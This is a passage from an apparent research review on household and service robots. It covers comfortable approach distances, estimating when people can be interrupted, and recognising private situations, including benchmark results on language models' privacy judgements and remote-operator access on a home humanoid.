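To avoid this, the robot has to detect the television, whether it is on, and which way Sam is facing. It can then draw a wedge from Sam's eyes to the edges of the screen and penalize paths that cross it. The wedge should disappear when Sam switches the television off or leaves the room. The wedge also has a height, because a robot vacuum can pass under Sam's line of sight and a humanoid cannot.

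Priya's video call takes up a different area, because her laptop's camera points towards her and the wall behind her. A planner that assigns only a small penalty to the space behind people would route the robot behind her chair and into her client's view. The correct map depends on what she is doing, but her position and posture might be the same if she were typing a letter.

Fang and colleagues' rule about audiences is a tested rule for this kind of space, but it covers where a robot stops, not whether it crosses in front of the audience on the way. Their system treats furniture and other surroundings mainly as obstacles, which they list as a limitation. The SocNav1 dataset comes closer to the television case because it records links between people and objects as well as between people. It contains 8,168 synthetic scenes, each rated from 0 to 100 for how appropriate the robot's position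 is.

### Where people stop an approaching robot

People can want different amounts of room from the same robot from one moment to the next. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) tested this with a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall. It walked straight towards 41 seated participants at 0.4 m/s from 3.5 m away, and they clicked a mouse to stop it when it was as close as they found comfortable. Each participant saw four arm postures in both a narrow room and a wide one. The robot's depth camera measured the distance from the robot to the centre of the chair once it had stopped.

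| Arm posture | Forward reach | Average stopping distance, narrow room | Average stopping distance, wide room | Boundary for 80% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| Flexed | 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| Extended | 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

Straightening the robot's arms extended its reach by 45 cm but added only 36 cm to the average stopping distance in the narrow room and 31 cm in the wide one. The gap between the participant and the nearest part of the robot therefore shrank by 9 to 14 cm. Participants evidently did not just keep a fixed gap in front of the hands, but Gao and colleagues cannot tell whether people were judging the trunk, the hands or the robot as a whole.

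The last column is the most useful for a planner. It comes from the Configuration-Aware Limit Model (CALM), which sets a boundary at the distance a chosen share of people would let the robot reach before stopping it. When its arms are down, a robot that halts at 88 cm stays outside the stopping distance of about 80% of participants. Halting at the average stopping distance of 62 to 66 cm would bring it too close for many of them.

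Gao and colleagues also calculated how a robot could use these boundaries. Suppose a robot with its arms straight out needs to get within 1.10 m of someone. If it kept its arms out, the estimated chance that the person would stop it would be 36%. To keep that chance to 20%, it would have to halt at 1.47 m, short of its target. If it lowered its arms there and then continued, it could reach 1.10 m with an estimated 8% chance of being stopped. Of 17 target distances from 0.80 to 1.60 m, a robot that could change posture reached ten, compared with three for a robot that could not.

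The calculation leaves out how people would react to a robot moving its arms a metre and a half in front of them. The experiment also used one robot, one speed and only frontal approaches, with participants mostly from a university community and an East Asian cultural background. Still, on the charger errand, the robot should not approach Priya's desk with its arm stretched out.

The comparison between the two rooms revealed a weakness in stopping distance as a measure of discomfort. Room size had no detectable effect on where participants stopped the robot, but 36 of the 41 said they felt more constrained by its closeness in the narrow room. Participants also rated their comfort slightly lower there, and their pupils were wider. Because they could respond only by clicking, the distances don't measure how uneasy they felt before they clicked.

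### Fitting the distance to one person

Designers can try to account for more of these factors or measure each user directly. Nahum and colleagues' taxonomy supports the first approach by sorting the influences on personal space into four groups: the human, the robot, the environment and the context. They built it partly from a classification that ChatGPT produced. When they applied it to 34 experiments from 2020 to 2024, they found that 25 took place in laboratories and only one outdoors in the real world. Twenty-three tested a single factor, so they can't show how factors such as a robot's speed and a person's posture jointly affect personal space.

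In *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling*, Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) tried measuring how close each user wanted a robot to come. A tablet showed a virtual robot moving around the user's real room. The robot fetched a virtual household object and approached, and the user pressed a stop button when the distance felt right. The robot then asked a question about the object to keep the activity interesting, and repeated the process from another angle.

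The software started with a general model, trained on SocNav1, that predicts discomfort on a scale from 0 to 100. Its inputs include the distance and angle between user and robot, the size of the room and the distances to its walls. Nigro and colleagues then adjusted the model to each of 24 students, using that student's own choices. When approach angles were chosen at random, the average error fell from 16.4 points to 12.0, a cut of 27%. A method meant to pick more informative angles cut the error only to 13.9, probably because it sampled a narrower range of them.

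When the same students stopped a physical robot, their average distances differed from the virtual ones by between zero and almost a metre, so the virtual robot was not always a good substitute for a real one. A statistical correction reduced the gap for the students on whom the researchers tested it. Fifteen people aged 54 to 87 also tried the system, mainly to judge how easy it was to use.

To train the general model, Nigro and colleagues kept only the 1,300 of 8,168 scenes that showed one person who was not interacting with any object. The model therefore describes how near a robot may come to someone who is doing nothing in particular. It could learn that Priya likes robots to stay 90 cm away, but not that she wants them out of the room during a call. It also requires her to sit through the activity, which a visitor or other bystander is unlikely to do.

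### Why the same distance can be welcome or unwelcome

Averages hide differences between cultures as well as between individuals. In one experiment that Samarakoon and colleagues tabulate, participants from a German culture left 0.86 m between a person and a small humanoid robot, while those from an Arab culture left 0.66 m. This 20 cm difference is larger than any adjustment in the sum based on 57 cm. But a robot that guessed someone's culture from their appearance and moved closer would often be wrong about the individual and might insult them. Personal traits are no safer to rely on, since pet owners let robots come closer than other people did in one study and kept them further away in another.

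The robot's behaviour matters too. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites experiments in which people felt less comfortable as a robot moved faster, and concludes that minimum distance is only one cause of discomfort. In another of the tabulated experiments, people approaching a robot stopped 0.72 m away when it was silent and 1.07 m away when it made 62 decibels of noise. *SensHRPS* (2025) concludes that comfortable distances are hard to generalise because preferences depend so much on context.

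A planner can account for speed and noise, since the robot can measure both, but the purpose of an approach is harder to include. In the trials behind the 57 cm average, people let a robot come to 49 cm when it needed to be near for a physical interaction, such as handing over an object, but kept it at 60 cm when it was talking to them or passing.

A robot bringing a glass of water should come within arm's reach of the person who asked for it. The same approach at the same speed could be an intrusion if the person hadn't asked, and stopping 20 cm earlier would not make it welcome.

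## How a robot estimates whether someone can be interrupted

Researchers use "interruptibility" to mean how acceptable an interruption would be to a person at a given moment. It depends partly on what the person is doing. A robot cannot measure interruptibility directly, so it relies on signs a colleague would also notice, such as talking, looking down or holding a phone. Whether the robot should interrupt also depends on how urgent its message is.

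### Sensors in offices and a living room

Early work aimed to stop phones and computers from interrupting people at bad moments. For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues recorded 602 hours of sound and video in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer prompted them to rate their interruptibility from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "highly non-interruptible". In 32% of cases, the administrators answered 5 or were too busy to answer.

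Before building any sensors, the researchers had people go through the recordings in 15-second stretches and mark what a sensor could have detected, such as talking, typing, a phone call or a guest in the room. Software then used these marks to learn a decision tree, a series of simple tests that ends in an answer. The tree had to predict whether the administrator was highly non-interruptible.

The decision tree was right 82.4% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 68% of the time. Forty observers who watched short clips of the same offices were right 76.9% of the time, about six percentage points better than always answering "no" for those clips. The comparison favours the tree because it had learned from the same four administrators' other answers, while the observers were strangers to them.

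Talking was the most useful sign. A sensor that detected only whether anyone in the room was talking would have been right 75.9% of the time. When Fogarty and colleagues detected talk automatically from the recorded sound and combined it with the time of day and the marks for phone, keyboard and mouse, the accuracy matched the observers' 76.9%.

On the full five-point scale, the observers rated the administrators as more interruptible than the administrators rated themselves in 50.5% of cases, and as less interruptible in only 18.7%. The researchers had told the observers to imagine walking in and deciding whether to interrupt. They suspect that people who want something tend to see others as available. A robot that learned from such observers would probably interrupt too often.

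Interruptibility may be harder to estimate in homes than in offices. Takemae, Ohno and colleagues (2006), in *Estimating Human Interruptibility in the Home for Remote Communication*, put a camera and a microphone in one Japanese family's living room for five days. Every 15 minutes, a timer prompted the mother and her adult daughter, if they were in the room, to rate how interruptible they were. The software's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the women's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

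Some of its errors would also be a problem for a household robot. The software confused sleeping with watching television because people keep still during both, although the women always gave sleep the worst rating for interruptions. It also made one estimate for the whole room, which failed when one person was asleep and another was writing. The same activity could get different ratings at different times of day, perhaps because of tiredness.

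### From a camera image to a decision

A mobile robot has to make its estimate with the sensors it carries. Banerjee, Silva and Chernova (2018), in *Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects*, describe a robot that did this while it worked. They started from a scale with four levels:

- **4:** the person is not busy and is aware of the robot.
- **3:** the person is not busy but is unaware of the robot.
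- **2:** the person is busy, but the robot may interrupt if necessary.
- **1:** the person is very busy, and the robot should not interrupt.

A rating of 0 means the robot cannot see or hear enough to tell. For their main experiment, which involved one person at a time, the researchers reduced the scale to "busy" and "interruptible".

The robot's software first finds the person in the camera image. Separate detectors then estimate which way the face is pointing (towards the robot, to the side or down), the angles of joints such as the elbows and shoulders, and which objects are nearby. The software combines these results into one list of numbers about two and a half times a second. If a detector misses something, the software uses the last known value.

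Objects help a robot make this estimate because they suggest what a person is doing. Someone in a lounge with a coffee mug is probably easier to interrupt than someone there with a laptop. In an earlier test on staged scenes, adding object labels to a person's position and gaze helped the classifier more than adding a long list of noisy body measurements. But people had labeled the objects by hand, and the researchers had added some errors to imitate automatic detection.

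The robot turned the stream of numbers into a label using a latent-dynamic conditional random field, a classifier that labels a whole sequence together. It scores each possible sequence of labels by how well the labels fit the observations and how plausible each change of label is. Judging each moment separately would make the label flicker, because someone who glances up from their work looks free for an instant.

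Suppose, for illustration, that each frame of a glance favours "interruptible" over "busy" by 2 to 1, and that every change of label divides the score by 5. Labelling a single frame "interruptible" takes one change and another change back, so the score is multiplied by 2 and divided by 25, and the frame is labelled "busy" instead. If the glance lasted five frames, or two seconds, the score would be multiplied by 32 and divided by 25, and the frames would be labelled "interruptible".

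The word "latent" refers to hidden states within each label. A busy person may reach for a part, read the instructions or hold still to compare two pieces. Nobody labels these patterns, but during training the classifier can assign them to different hidden states and learn which tends to follow which. It then calculates

P(labels | observations) = Σ P(hidden states | observations)

where the sum covers every sequence of hidden states that belongs to those labels. A pause between two bursts of building can then count as part of being busy.

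*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) reports that an older version of the classifier did relatively poorly in pilot runs. Its F1 was 0.79, and its label often switched back and forth when the scene was almost still. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if software finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. A new version that included body pose reached 0.87, and its labels were much steadier. The researchers had also changed other parts of the software, so pose may not explain the whole improvement.

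Two other kinds of classifier scored about as well on recordings, but on the robot their labels often changed after tiny changes in the scene, so Banerjee and colleagues chose the conditional random field. As a further precaution, the robot approached only once the person had been labeled "interruptible" for 2.5 seconds without a break.

### An experiment with 42 people

To test the robot, the researchers asked 42 people in their twenties to build structures out of wooden pieces. The researchers also faked technical faults to give the participants breaks, so that the robot would sometimes find them free. The robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own building tasks. Each time, it stopped at an observation point, then approached, asked aloud and waited up to two minutes for a response.

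The participants were in three groups of 14, which differed only in how the robot chose when to interrupt. It used a random delay for one group, the classifier for another, and a signal from a hidden person watching through its camera for the third. Two people took turns in the hidden role, and one was more cautious than the other.

| Measure | Random delay | Classifier | Hidden person |
|---|---|---|---|
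| Average wait before approaching a busy person | 16.5 s | 49.4 s | 175 s |
| Average wait before approaching an idle person | 19.3 s | 10.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Share of requests made during a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Requests ignored per person (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Time before people started the robot's task, for requests made during a build (median) | 45.8 s | 43.0 s | 17.0 s |
| Combined rating for timing and considerateness (median) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

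The classifier improved the robot's timing, but almost a third of its requests still came during a build. One likely reason is that a build lasted several minutes, and the classifier had to be wrong for only 2.5 seconds in a row to send the robot over.

Good timing also helped the robot's own work, but the gains were clear only when the hidden person chose when to interrupt. People then started the robot's task sooner and ignored fewer requests. When the classifier chose, both results were close to those for random delays. The experiment shows that a robot can save time by interrupting at good moments, but not that this classifier identified them well enough to do so.

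Participants noticed the classifier's better timing. They gave it a combined rating of 7 on two five-point questions, compared with 4 for random delays and 9 for the hidden person. Some of the credit may have been misplaced, because several people in the classifier group praised the robot for waiting silently at their table, which it did in every group.

### Why people got just as much done

Participants in all three groups completed about the same number of tasks. They could put the robot off for two minutes while they finished fitting a piece, or ignore it. Their work also stayed in view, whereas a message on a computer screen can cover the document someone is writing.

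How the researchers counted tasks also matters, because they included the robot's requests in the total. People whose robot had a hidden operator received fewer requests but also ignored fewer, and these effects on the total roughly cancelled out.

These results don't show that interruptions are harmless. The robot interrupted people in every group, so the experiment could only compare better and worse timing. It counted finished tasks but did not measure how long people took to find their place again, which Banerjee and colleagues expect would have differed between random delays and the classifier. With only 14 people in each group, it could also have missed a small drop in output.

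The task was also forgiving. Earlier studies that the researchers cite found significant losses when people had to handle an on-screen interruption immediately. Priya is in a similar position during her call because she cannot ask her client to wait while she finishes with the robot.

### Joining a conversation

In a group, a robot has to consider several people at once. Researchers built a system to estimate how interruptible people in a group are and tried it on CommU, a 30 cm tall desktop robot. They first filmed six pairs of students talking, writing and using their phones. Raters watched one-second clips and scored how easy each student was to interrupt, from 1 (only for an emergency such as a house fire) to 7 (for any message).

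A small neural network learned to predict these scores from three inputs: whether the person was speaking now and in the recent past, which way their head was turned, and where they were looking. What the person said was not an input, partly because speech recognition would have delayed the robot. The predictions were better with head and gaze direction included than with speech activity alone.

CommU then joined groups of three people around a table. It either spoke immediately, waited to speak until all three people scored above 4, or raised its hand while it waited. The first two groups did not understand the raised hand, so the researchers made CommU add "Excuse me" after five seconds and, if necessary, "Can I say something?" They based their results on the remaining 12 people.

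Raising a hand got CommU into the conversation much sooner than waiting quietly, and in 53% of cases the gesture alone was enough. People tended to rate waiting as the most polite, raising a hand as what they would most like in a meeting, and speaking immediately as the worst on both counts. None of these differences in ratings was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence of what people prefer. CommU also raised its hand without checking the conversation first, so the gesture could itself be a small interruption.

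Even when a robot finds a good moment to speak, it may be better for it to stay silent. *Jarvis* (2026), a paper on a speech agent for groups, notes that turn-taking software predicts when someone could speak but not whether the agent should. Anything the agent says takes up time that a person might have used to speak.

There may also be several good moments to interrupt, or none that everyone likes. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) asked participants in real group chats to judge when an AI should have made a given contribution. It accepted more than one answer and treated lasting disagreement as a real difference between people. The chats were in text, where a badly timed message is easier to ignore than a spoken one.

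### Asking a vision-language model

Newer systems can describe a scene in words and use a general-purpose model to assess it. Sasabuchi, Wake and colleagues (2025), in *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models*, tested this on 84 situations from existing videos and photographs. They gave GPT-4o information about the person and a line about the robot's task, and asked for an action and a reason. The instructions included an example and a reminder that some people may be uncomfortable with the robot.

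In some versions, GPT-4o received a note on whether the person was facing the robot, a one-sentence description of the scene from a smaller VLM, or both. In another, it received the image itself.

To test how urgency affected the model's decisions, the researchers used pictures of people phoning, taking photographs and watching television. When the robot only had updates to pass on, every version given the image or a description of it waited in all three cases. The version given only the direction the person was facing tried to speak each time, even during the phone call. When the robot had an urgent warning, the four versions spoke in 11 of 12 cases. These choices are sensible, but three pictures are a very small test.

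Everyday activities gave less stable results. The researchers used 25 pictures of people doing things like cooking, reading and brushing their teeth, where either speaking or waiting could be reasonable. Changing the robot's task from giving updates to giving fliers to willing people had opposite effects depending on the input. When GPT-4o worked from the image, it spoke in 12 of the 25 cases with updates and 18 with fliers. When it worked from the written description and the note on gaze, it spoke in 10 cases with updates and 7 with fliers.

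Some errors came from missing detail. One description mentioned that a man was walking but not that he was walking towards the robot, and GPT-4o classified him as a passer-by. Other errors came from the task itself. When instructed to help anyone who needed it, GPT-4o identified a need for help in pictures of people who were not seeking any. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but no model can recover a detail that the description leaves out.

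Video can show whether someone is coming or going. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a hidden operator drive a wheeled rubbish bin around a university café for five days and approach people whether or not they seemed free. The researchers then replayed 30 of the recorded encounters to test software that could make the operator's decisions.

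The software queried a VLM only when someone glanced at the robot, or when the robot came within 1.2 m of someone who had not looked at it. This took 129 queries, whereas asking about every visible person every two seconds would have taken 487.

For each query, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a few-second clip with a coloured box around one person. It was prompted for a timed list of the person's actions, whether they seemed to want to interact, and whether the robot should approach, leave or keep probing for a clearer sign. The software analysed each clip five times and defaulted to probing if it could not reconcile the five results.

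For clips that began with a glance, an expert judged 60% of the descriptions and 73% or 74% of the actions correct, depending on how the software combined its five analyses. The model sometimes missed a brief gesture or invented one but still identified the person's general attitude, so its descriptions don't reliably explain why it chose an action. When the software chose to probe because it was uncertain, the expert considered this appropriate in fewer than half of the cases, so probing was not a safe fallback. The people in the clips were recorded and could not react to the software's choices, for example by waving the robot away.

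Developers can put rules about urgency into a model's instructions. *ProAct* (2026) describes a system for embodied social agents in which the model may interrupt only for matters such as safety or urgent corrections, and must wait for a natural pause. For people who seem annoyed by earlier interruptions, the instruction is to "reduce interruption threshold further". Taken literally, this would make the model interrupt them more, though the developers presumably meant it to interrupt them less.

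Some current systems hardly ever speak first, which is the opposite problem from intruding. *EgoVoice* (2026) reports tests of assistants that had to offer spoken guidance during physical tasks. The commercial services scored an F1 of at most 0.03 for timing, because they responded only when the user talked, and people working with their hands are mostly silent. A model trained for this task reached 0.274, and further training raised this by 0.05.

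A robot in a shop or reception area should sometimes offer help or give a warning, but it should leave people alone when they are reading, using a phone or chatting. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five real-time services on a range of tasks in such places, including both kinds of case. No service did consistently well across the benchmark.

### Looking idle and looking away

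Thinking is easy to mistake for doing nothing. If Priya gazes out of the window between calls, she may be resting or working out what to tell her client. A sensor that detects only talking would classify her as free either way, and a camera might too.

A classifier trained on people's judgements can still confuse looking busy with being busy. Banerjee and colleagues used labels from people who watched the participants, because the build schedule did not always match how busy someone looked, so their classifier learned to recognise who looked busy. That worked reasonably well for people handling wooden blocks, but it would be less reliable for someone reading a contract.

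Gaze can mislead a robot too. Someone waiting for a kettle to boil may be happy to talk but have their back to the robot, which is why the four-level scale separates being free from being aware of the robot. Someone who stares at the robot may be inviting it over or just be curious about a moving bin. Someone who keeps reading as the robot approaches may not have noticed it, or may be ignoring it in the hope that it will go away.

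## How a robot recognises that a situation is private

Priya may be free to talk and still have something private in view, so the robot has to judge privacy separately from interruptibility. The evidence it needs depends on which account of privacy its designers adopt.

### Two accounts of privacy

In *The Environment and Social Behavior* (1975), the psychologist Irwin Altman treated privacy as selective control over access to oneself or one's group. People open and close that access many times a day, using words, posture, clothing and doors. They can also end up with more privacy than they want, which Altman regarded as isolation. A robot that follows this account looks for signs that someone is limiting access at that moment. For example, if Priya has put on a headset and pushed the door most of the way shut, the robot can recognise that the situation is private without knowing what her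 call is about.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, from 2004, holds that information should flow as people expect in the setting where they share it. Five facts describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. On the call, a client might be telling Priya in confidence about personal debts, to get her advice. If the robot records this, it becomes a new recipient, and repeating the information to Sam or uploading it to the robot's maker adds another. The client, whom the robot never meets, has the most to lose. A robot that follows this account has to work out what kind of information it is picking up and who would receive it.

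The accounts disagree about whether a robot violates Priya's privacy by standing in her study with every sensor off. No information flows, but she is no longer alone. In *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 American households to design a robot that would respect their privacy. One participant, who had been watching films the night before and wanted to be alone, said that even having the robot in the same space would be "kind of weird". *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, a thesis, argues that research on robot ethics misses some privacy concerns because it generally treats privacy as the appropriate distribution of information.

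Conversely, Priya might invite the robot in and still object if its maker received a picture of her desk. Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017) cover both cases in *Averting Robot Eyes* by separating "data privacy" problems from "boundary management" problems. Their third type, social and relational problems, might include a lonely person confiding in a robot because it seems like a friend.

### Clues and how they mislead

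A robot cannot observe a wish for privacy or an expectation about information directly, so it has to rely on clues.

| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Closed or half-closed door | Someone wants to be left alone | People also shut doors against draughts and noise, and leave them open when they think nobody is home |
| Type of room | Bedrooms and bathrooms are private | An empty bathroom may need cleaning, and a couple may have a painful talk in the kitchen |
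| Undress | Nobody should be watching | Someone sunbathing may not mind, and someone fully dressed may be injecting insulin |
| Lowered voices | The speakers are keeping something from others | A baby may be asleep nearby, and some people discuss their test results loudly |
| Documents and screens | The contents are confidential | A recipe and a bank statement look alike from the hall, and telling them apart means reading them |
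| Who is present | A visitor should not hear household matters | A visiting nurse may need to hear what a neighbour should not, and a caller on speakerphone is invisible |

One clue is often weak by itself. Suppose Priya is doing something private in the study one time in ten, and she half closes the door on 90% of private occasions and 30% of the others. Out of 100 occasions, the door would be half closed on 9 private ones and 27 others, so a half-closed door means a 25% chance of privacy. If she also wears a headset on 80% of private occasions and 10% of the others, regardless of the door, seeing both clues raises the chance to 73%. The robot can check the door from the hall, but has to look into the room to see the headset.

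People's attempts to hide something could be another clue. In *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors in a Home*, Caine, Šabanović and Carter (2012) studied such attempts with 18 people aged 69 to 88 in a five-room research house. Each participant prepared a surprise party for a caregiver who they imagined was monitoring them. Six did so in front of a wall-mounted camera, six near a stationary robot with a webcam on top, and six while the same kind of robot followed them.

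Four of the six people with the camera tried to hide what they were doing, compared with one of six in each robot group. Participants covered the camera, spoke vaguely on the phone, walked backwards or held the flowers behind their backs. Caine and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected a moving robot to remind people that it was watching. If the device made no difference, a gap this large between the camera and the robots would still arise about 6% of the time, so the result could be due to chance.

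The interviews did not settle why people hid less from the robots. Participants in all three groups broadly understood that the device could observe them, but some assumed that the caregiver would not be watching at that moment. One participant said of the moving robot, "I paid no attention to it." If the finding holds up, a robot should not assume that someone who does not hide has agreed to be watched.

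### How well language models judge privacy

Some newer robots leave this kind of judgement to a general-purpose model. In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Li and Li (2025) tested 16 such models on more than 400 scenarios. The models received lists of objects and their positions in a formal planning language, and some parts of the benchmark added notes on sights and sounds, such as five people at a table. The models received no camera images, so the benchmark tests judgement separately from vision.

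In one part, the models had to list the sensitive objects on a surface such as a desk, where one item, such as a passport, was private. On average, they listed the private item 64% of the time when there were three other objects and 52% of the time when there were 30. They also listed many harmless objects. A list that included the private item scored 1 divided by its length, so a list of four objects scored 0.25. A list without the private item scored 0. The average score fell from 0.46 with three other objects to 0.29 with 30.

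Fourteen of the 16 models tended to interpret "sensitive" as dangerous or fragile and picked items such as knives and glass cups. The wording of the question may have encouraged this. Even so, a robot that made the same mistake would take no special care with private items such as passports.

Another part tested whether models adjusted to a change in the setting. Cleaning, for example, is fine in an empty room but not during a private meeting. The models had to choose among three actions that human raters had scored as appropriate, neutral and inappropriate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 59%. Three models scored 18%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Models often preferred the neutral action, which would explain the scores below chance. The published scores are consistent with a test of only 22 questions, so small gaps between models mean little.

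In the hardest scenarios, a chore conflicted with an unstated privacy rule. In one, someone hides a gift on a desk and talks about a surprise, and the robot is then told to move everything on the desk. The models' plans disturbed or revealed the private item in 71% to 98% of trials. When GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, was given three actions to choose from, only one of which violated privacy, it always chose an acceptable one. But when it had to write the plan itself, it violated privacy in 78% of trials.

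More reasoning sometimes led to more privacy violations. With its reasoning mode on, one Qwen model completed 21% of the chore on average, up from 0%, but its rate of privacy violations rose from 78% to 98%.

The models did much better when the right action was to override privacy, such as by alerting the authorities after a cry for help from a neighbouring flat. Given a choice between one right and one wrong action, the main models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. But these emergencies were clear-cut, unlike most household scenes. The scores are also more useful for showing kinds of error than for ranking today's models, because newer models have replaced the ones Shen and colleagues tested. The human ratings came from five researchers familiar with American norms.

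### A robot tutor with someone else in the room

The gift scenarios involve information that one person may have and another may not. *For You, Not for Everyone* tested a simpler version on a real robot, which taught Japanese words to 40 adults. Each learner sat half a metre from the robot, which had a moving head and a phone for a display. Partway through the lesson, a bystander came in, sat about 2 m away and appeared busy writing. The robot then mocked the learner's pronunciation and handwriting, using the same words for everyone, however well they had done.

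For half of the learners, the robot said the criticism aloud. For the other half, it first swept its camera about 45 degrees to each side. Once it detected a second person, it turned its body and display away from that person, spoke briefly to get the learner's attention and showed the criticism silently on the display.

Learners rated the second version 5.84 out of 7 for privacy awareness, compared with 3.36 for the robot that spoke aloud. They also rated it higher for social competence, at 4.85 compared with 3.53. Their average embarrassment was lower, at 2.75 compared with 3.85, but with groups of 20 this difference could be due to chance. Some learners objected that the remarks were rude, and one felt awkward because the bystander might notice a bad performance. Turning the display away could not help with either problem. It limited the flow of information, but the bystander still had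 access to the learner in Altman's sense.

The robot's task was also easier than it would be in a home, because the researchers had already decided which remarks were sensitive and the bystander always sat in the same place. The robot detected that someone else was present but did not account for who it was, so it would have treated a spouse and a stranger alike. The researchers did not measure what the bystander could hear or read, so the ratings show only that the robot seemed discreet.

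To protect the learner's privacy from a bystander, the robot in *For You, Not for Everyone* recorded 50 samples of the learner's face and pose, then searched the room for anyone who did not match. This method required the camera to observe the bystander as well as the learner.

### Sensing a scene to learn that it is private

A robot nearly always has to sense a scene before it can learn that it should not have. A camera can detect that someone is undressed only by capturing them undressed. The same problem arises with sound. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) write in *NEO Home Robot* that 1X's humanoid recognises when someone is addressing it, so that it listens only when appropriate. But to recognise this from sound, its software also has to process speech meant for other people.

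When a robot looks in on someone in the bathroom, the harm depends partly on what happens to the image. If the robot discards it within a second and nobody else receives it, there may be little wrong with the flow of information. But on Altman's account, the person lost control of access as soon as the robot looked in. A remedy such as deleting the image can therefore satisfy an account based on information flow but not Altman's.

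Knocking does well on both, because the person decides whether to let the robot in before it has sensed much more than the door. Several households told Li and colleagues that a robot that asked before entering would be more respectful than one that assumed it could come in, even though asking is more intrusive. But knocking interrupts people. Priya would have to answer in the middle of her call, and if she said nothing, the robot could not tell whether she was busy, asleep or out.

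A robot can also use sensors that capture less detail, such as motion sensors, which Li and colleagues recommend for routine work. ARIIA's evidence review *Privacy and safety* reports that older people found video cameras more invasive than sensors for things like heart rate, partly because a stranger could be watching the video. A motion sensor can show that the bathroom is occupied without showing who is in it. But it cannot detect a bank statement on a table, so a robot with only motion sensors would either miss some private scenes or stay out of many ordinary ones. Low-detail data can also be revealing, since a record of someone's trips to the bathroom at night is close to medical information.

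Processing images on the robot keeps them from the maker, as long as the robot does not send them later. The tutor worked this way, and its software erased the learner's profile after the lesson. The robot still sees the person, and a household cannot easily check that nothing leaves the machine. Participants in the household study considered local storage the most secure option, but some noted they would have to clear it themselves before it filled up.

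One advantage of turning the camera away is that people can see it happen. *For You, Not for Everyone* cites an experiment in which people worried less about a robot observing them once it had turned its back. About half of the households suggested visible actions like this, including tilting the camera towards the ceiling. Almost all wanted a physical control such as a lens cover or an off button. Several people said they did not believe a smart speaker had stopped listening until they unplugged it.

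A robot that turned its head away but kept recording would violate "honest anthropomorphism", one of Kaminski and colleagues' five design principles for home robots. If the robot does stop sensing, however, it cannot detect when the private moment has ended or whether someone has fallen.

Deleting records limits who can see them later. One parent pointed out that people cannot delete a friend's memories but can delete a robot's. But by then the robot has already recorded the scene, and deletion removes examples that could have taught it that such scenes are private. The households also wanted to review recordings before the robot kept them, some every night and others once a month. In a shared home, one resident might then look through pictures of another to decide which are too private to keep.

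A robot does not have to recognise that an area is private if the area is marked as no-go, and almost every household wanted limits on where or when the robot could go. But a robot parked just outside a forbidden room can still see and hear into it, as Li and colleagues note. *Privacy at Home*, by Schulz, Herstad and Holone, considers the more extreme case of a robot that can see through walls. A closed door would still signal to such a robot that someone wanted privacy, but would not stop it from seeing in.

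Fixed areas also work poorly for rooms whose use changes. Priya's study, for example, is private only during calls. Some households first banned the robot from bathrooms and bedrooms, then reconsidered when they imagined it cleaning those rooms. Members of the same household sometimes disagreed about which rooms to forbid. One participant disliked having to plan around the robot's routes and schedule, and described feeling "held hostage".

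The participants were reacting to a single session with a robot in a laboratory furnished as a living room, so people may want different protections after a year of living with one. Some suggested that the robot should stop recording when it noticed someone on the phone. For Priya, this would be more useful than banning the robot from the study, but the robot would have to notice the call first.

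A robot can reduce the problem by starting with the sensor that reveals least. At the study, it could check the door with a range sensor, knock, and switch on its camera only after Priya lets it in. This order helps less in an open-plan flat, where the robot has no doorway to stop at.

### What remote operators can see

Minimising what a robot's software can access does little good if a person is watching through its cameras. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported in October that 1X's household robot NEO, by then on sale for about $20,000, was still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as autonomous by default, with remote "Experts" for chores it does not know. According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, the company had not specified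 which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. Fortune (2025) noted that the robot did none of its tasks autonomously in an earlier test by a Wall Street Journal reporter.

NEO has two fisheye cameras and four microphones. During a remote session, the operator sees everything the cameras capture, according to Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*.

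The owner controls most of the protections. The Jerusalem Post reported that owners can use an app to decide when an operator may take over and for which tasks. They can also mark no-go zones and have the system blur people from the operator's view. However, the company also planned to ask early buyers to let operators look into their homes to collect training data. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that owners can opt out of some collection and sharing of data from the live video.

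Blurring protects Priya's appearance, but it would leave her laptop screen readable unless the software blurred that too, and it doesn't mask her client's voice. It also works only if the software finds her in the image, so a person half hidden behind a door might stay visible.

Guests and children have much less control. Gadget Review reports that rings around NEO's ears light up during remote control, which helps only people who can see them and know what they mean. 1X's product page lists no separate controls for guests or children. Li and colleagues recommend a guest mode that blocks access to household data and refuses visitors' orders unless a member of the household approves. That would protect the household but would not stop the robot from recording guests. Some participants suggested unplugging the robot or asking guests for consent.

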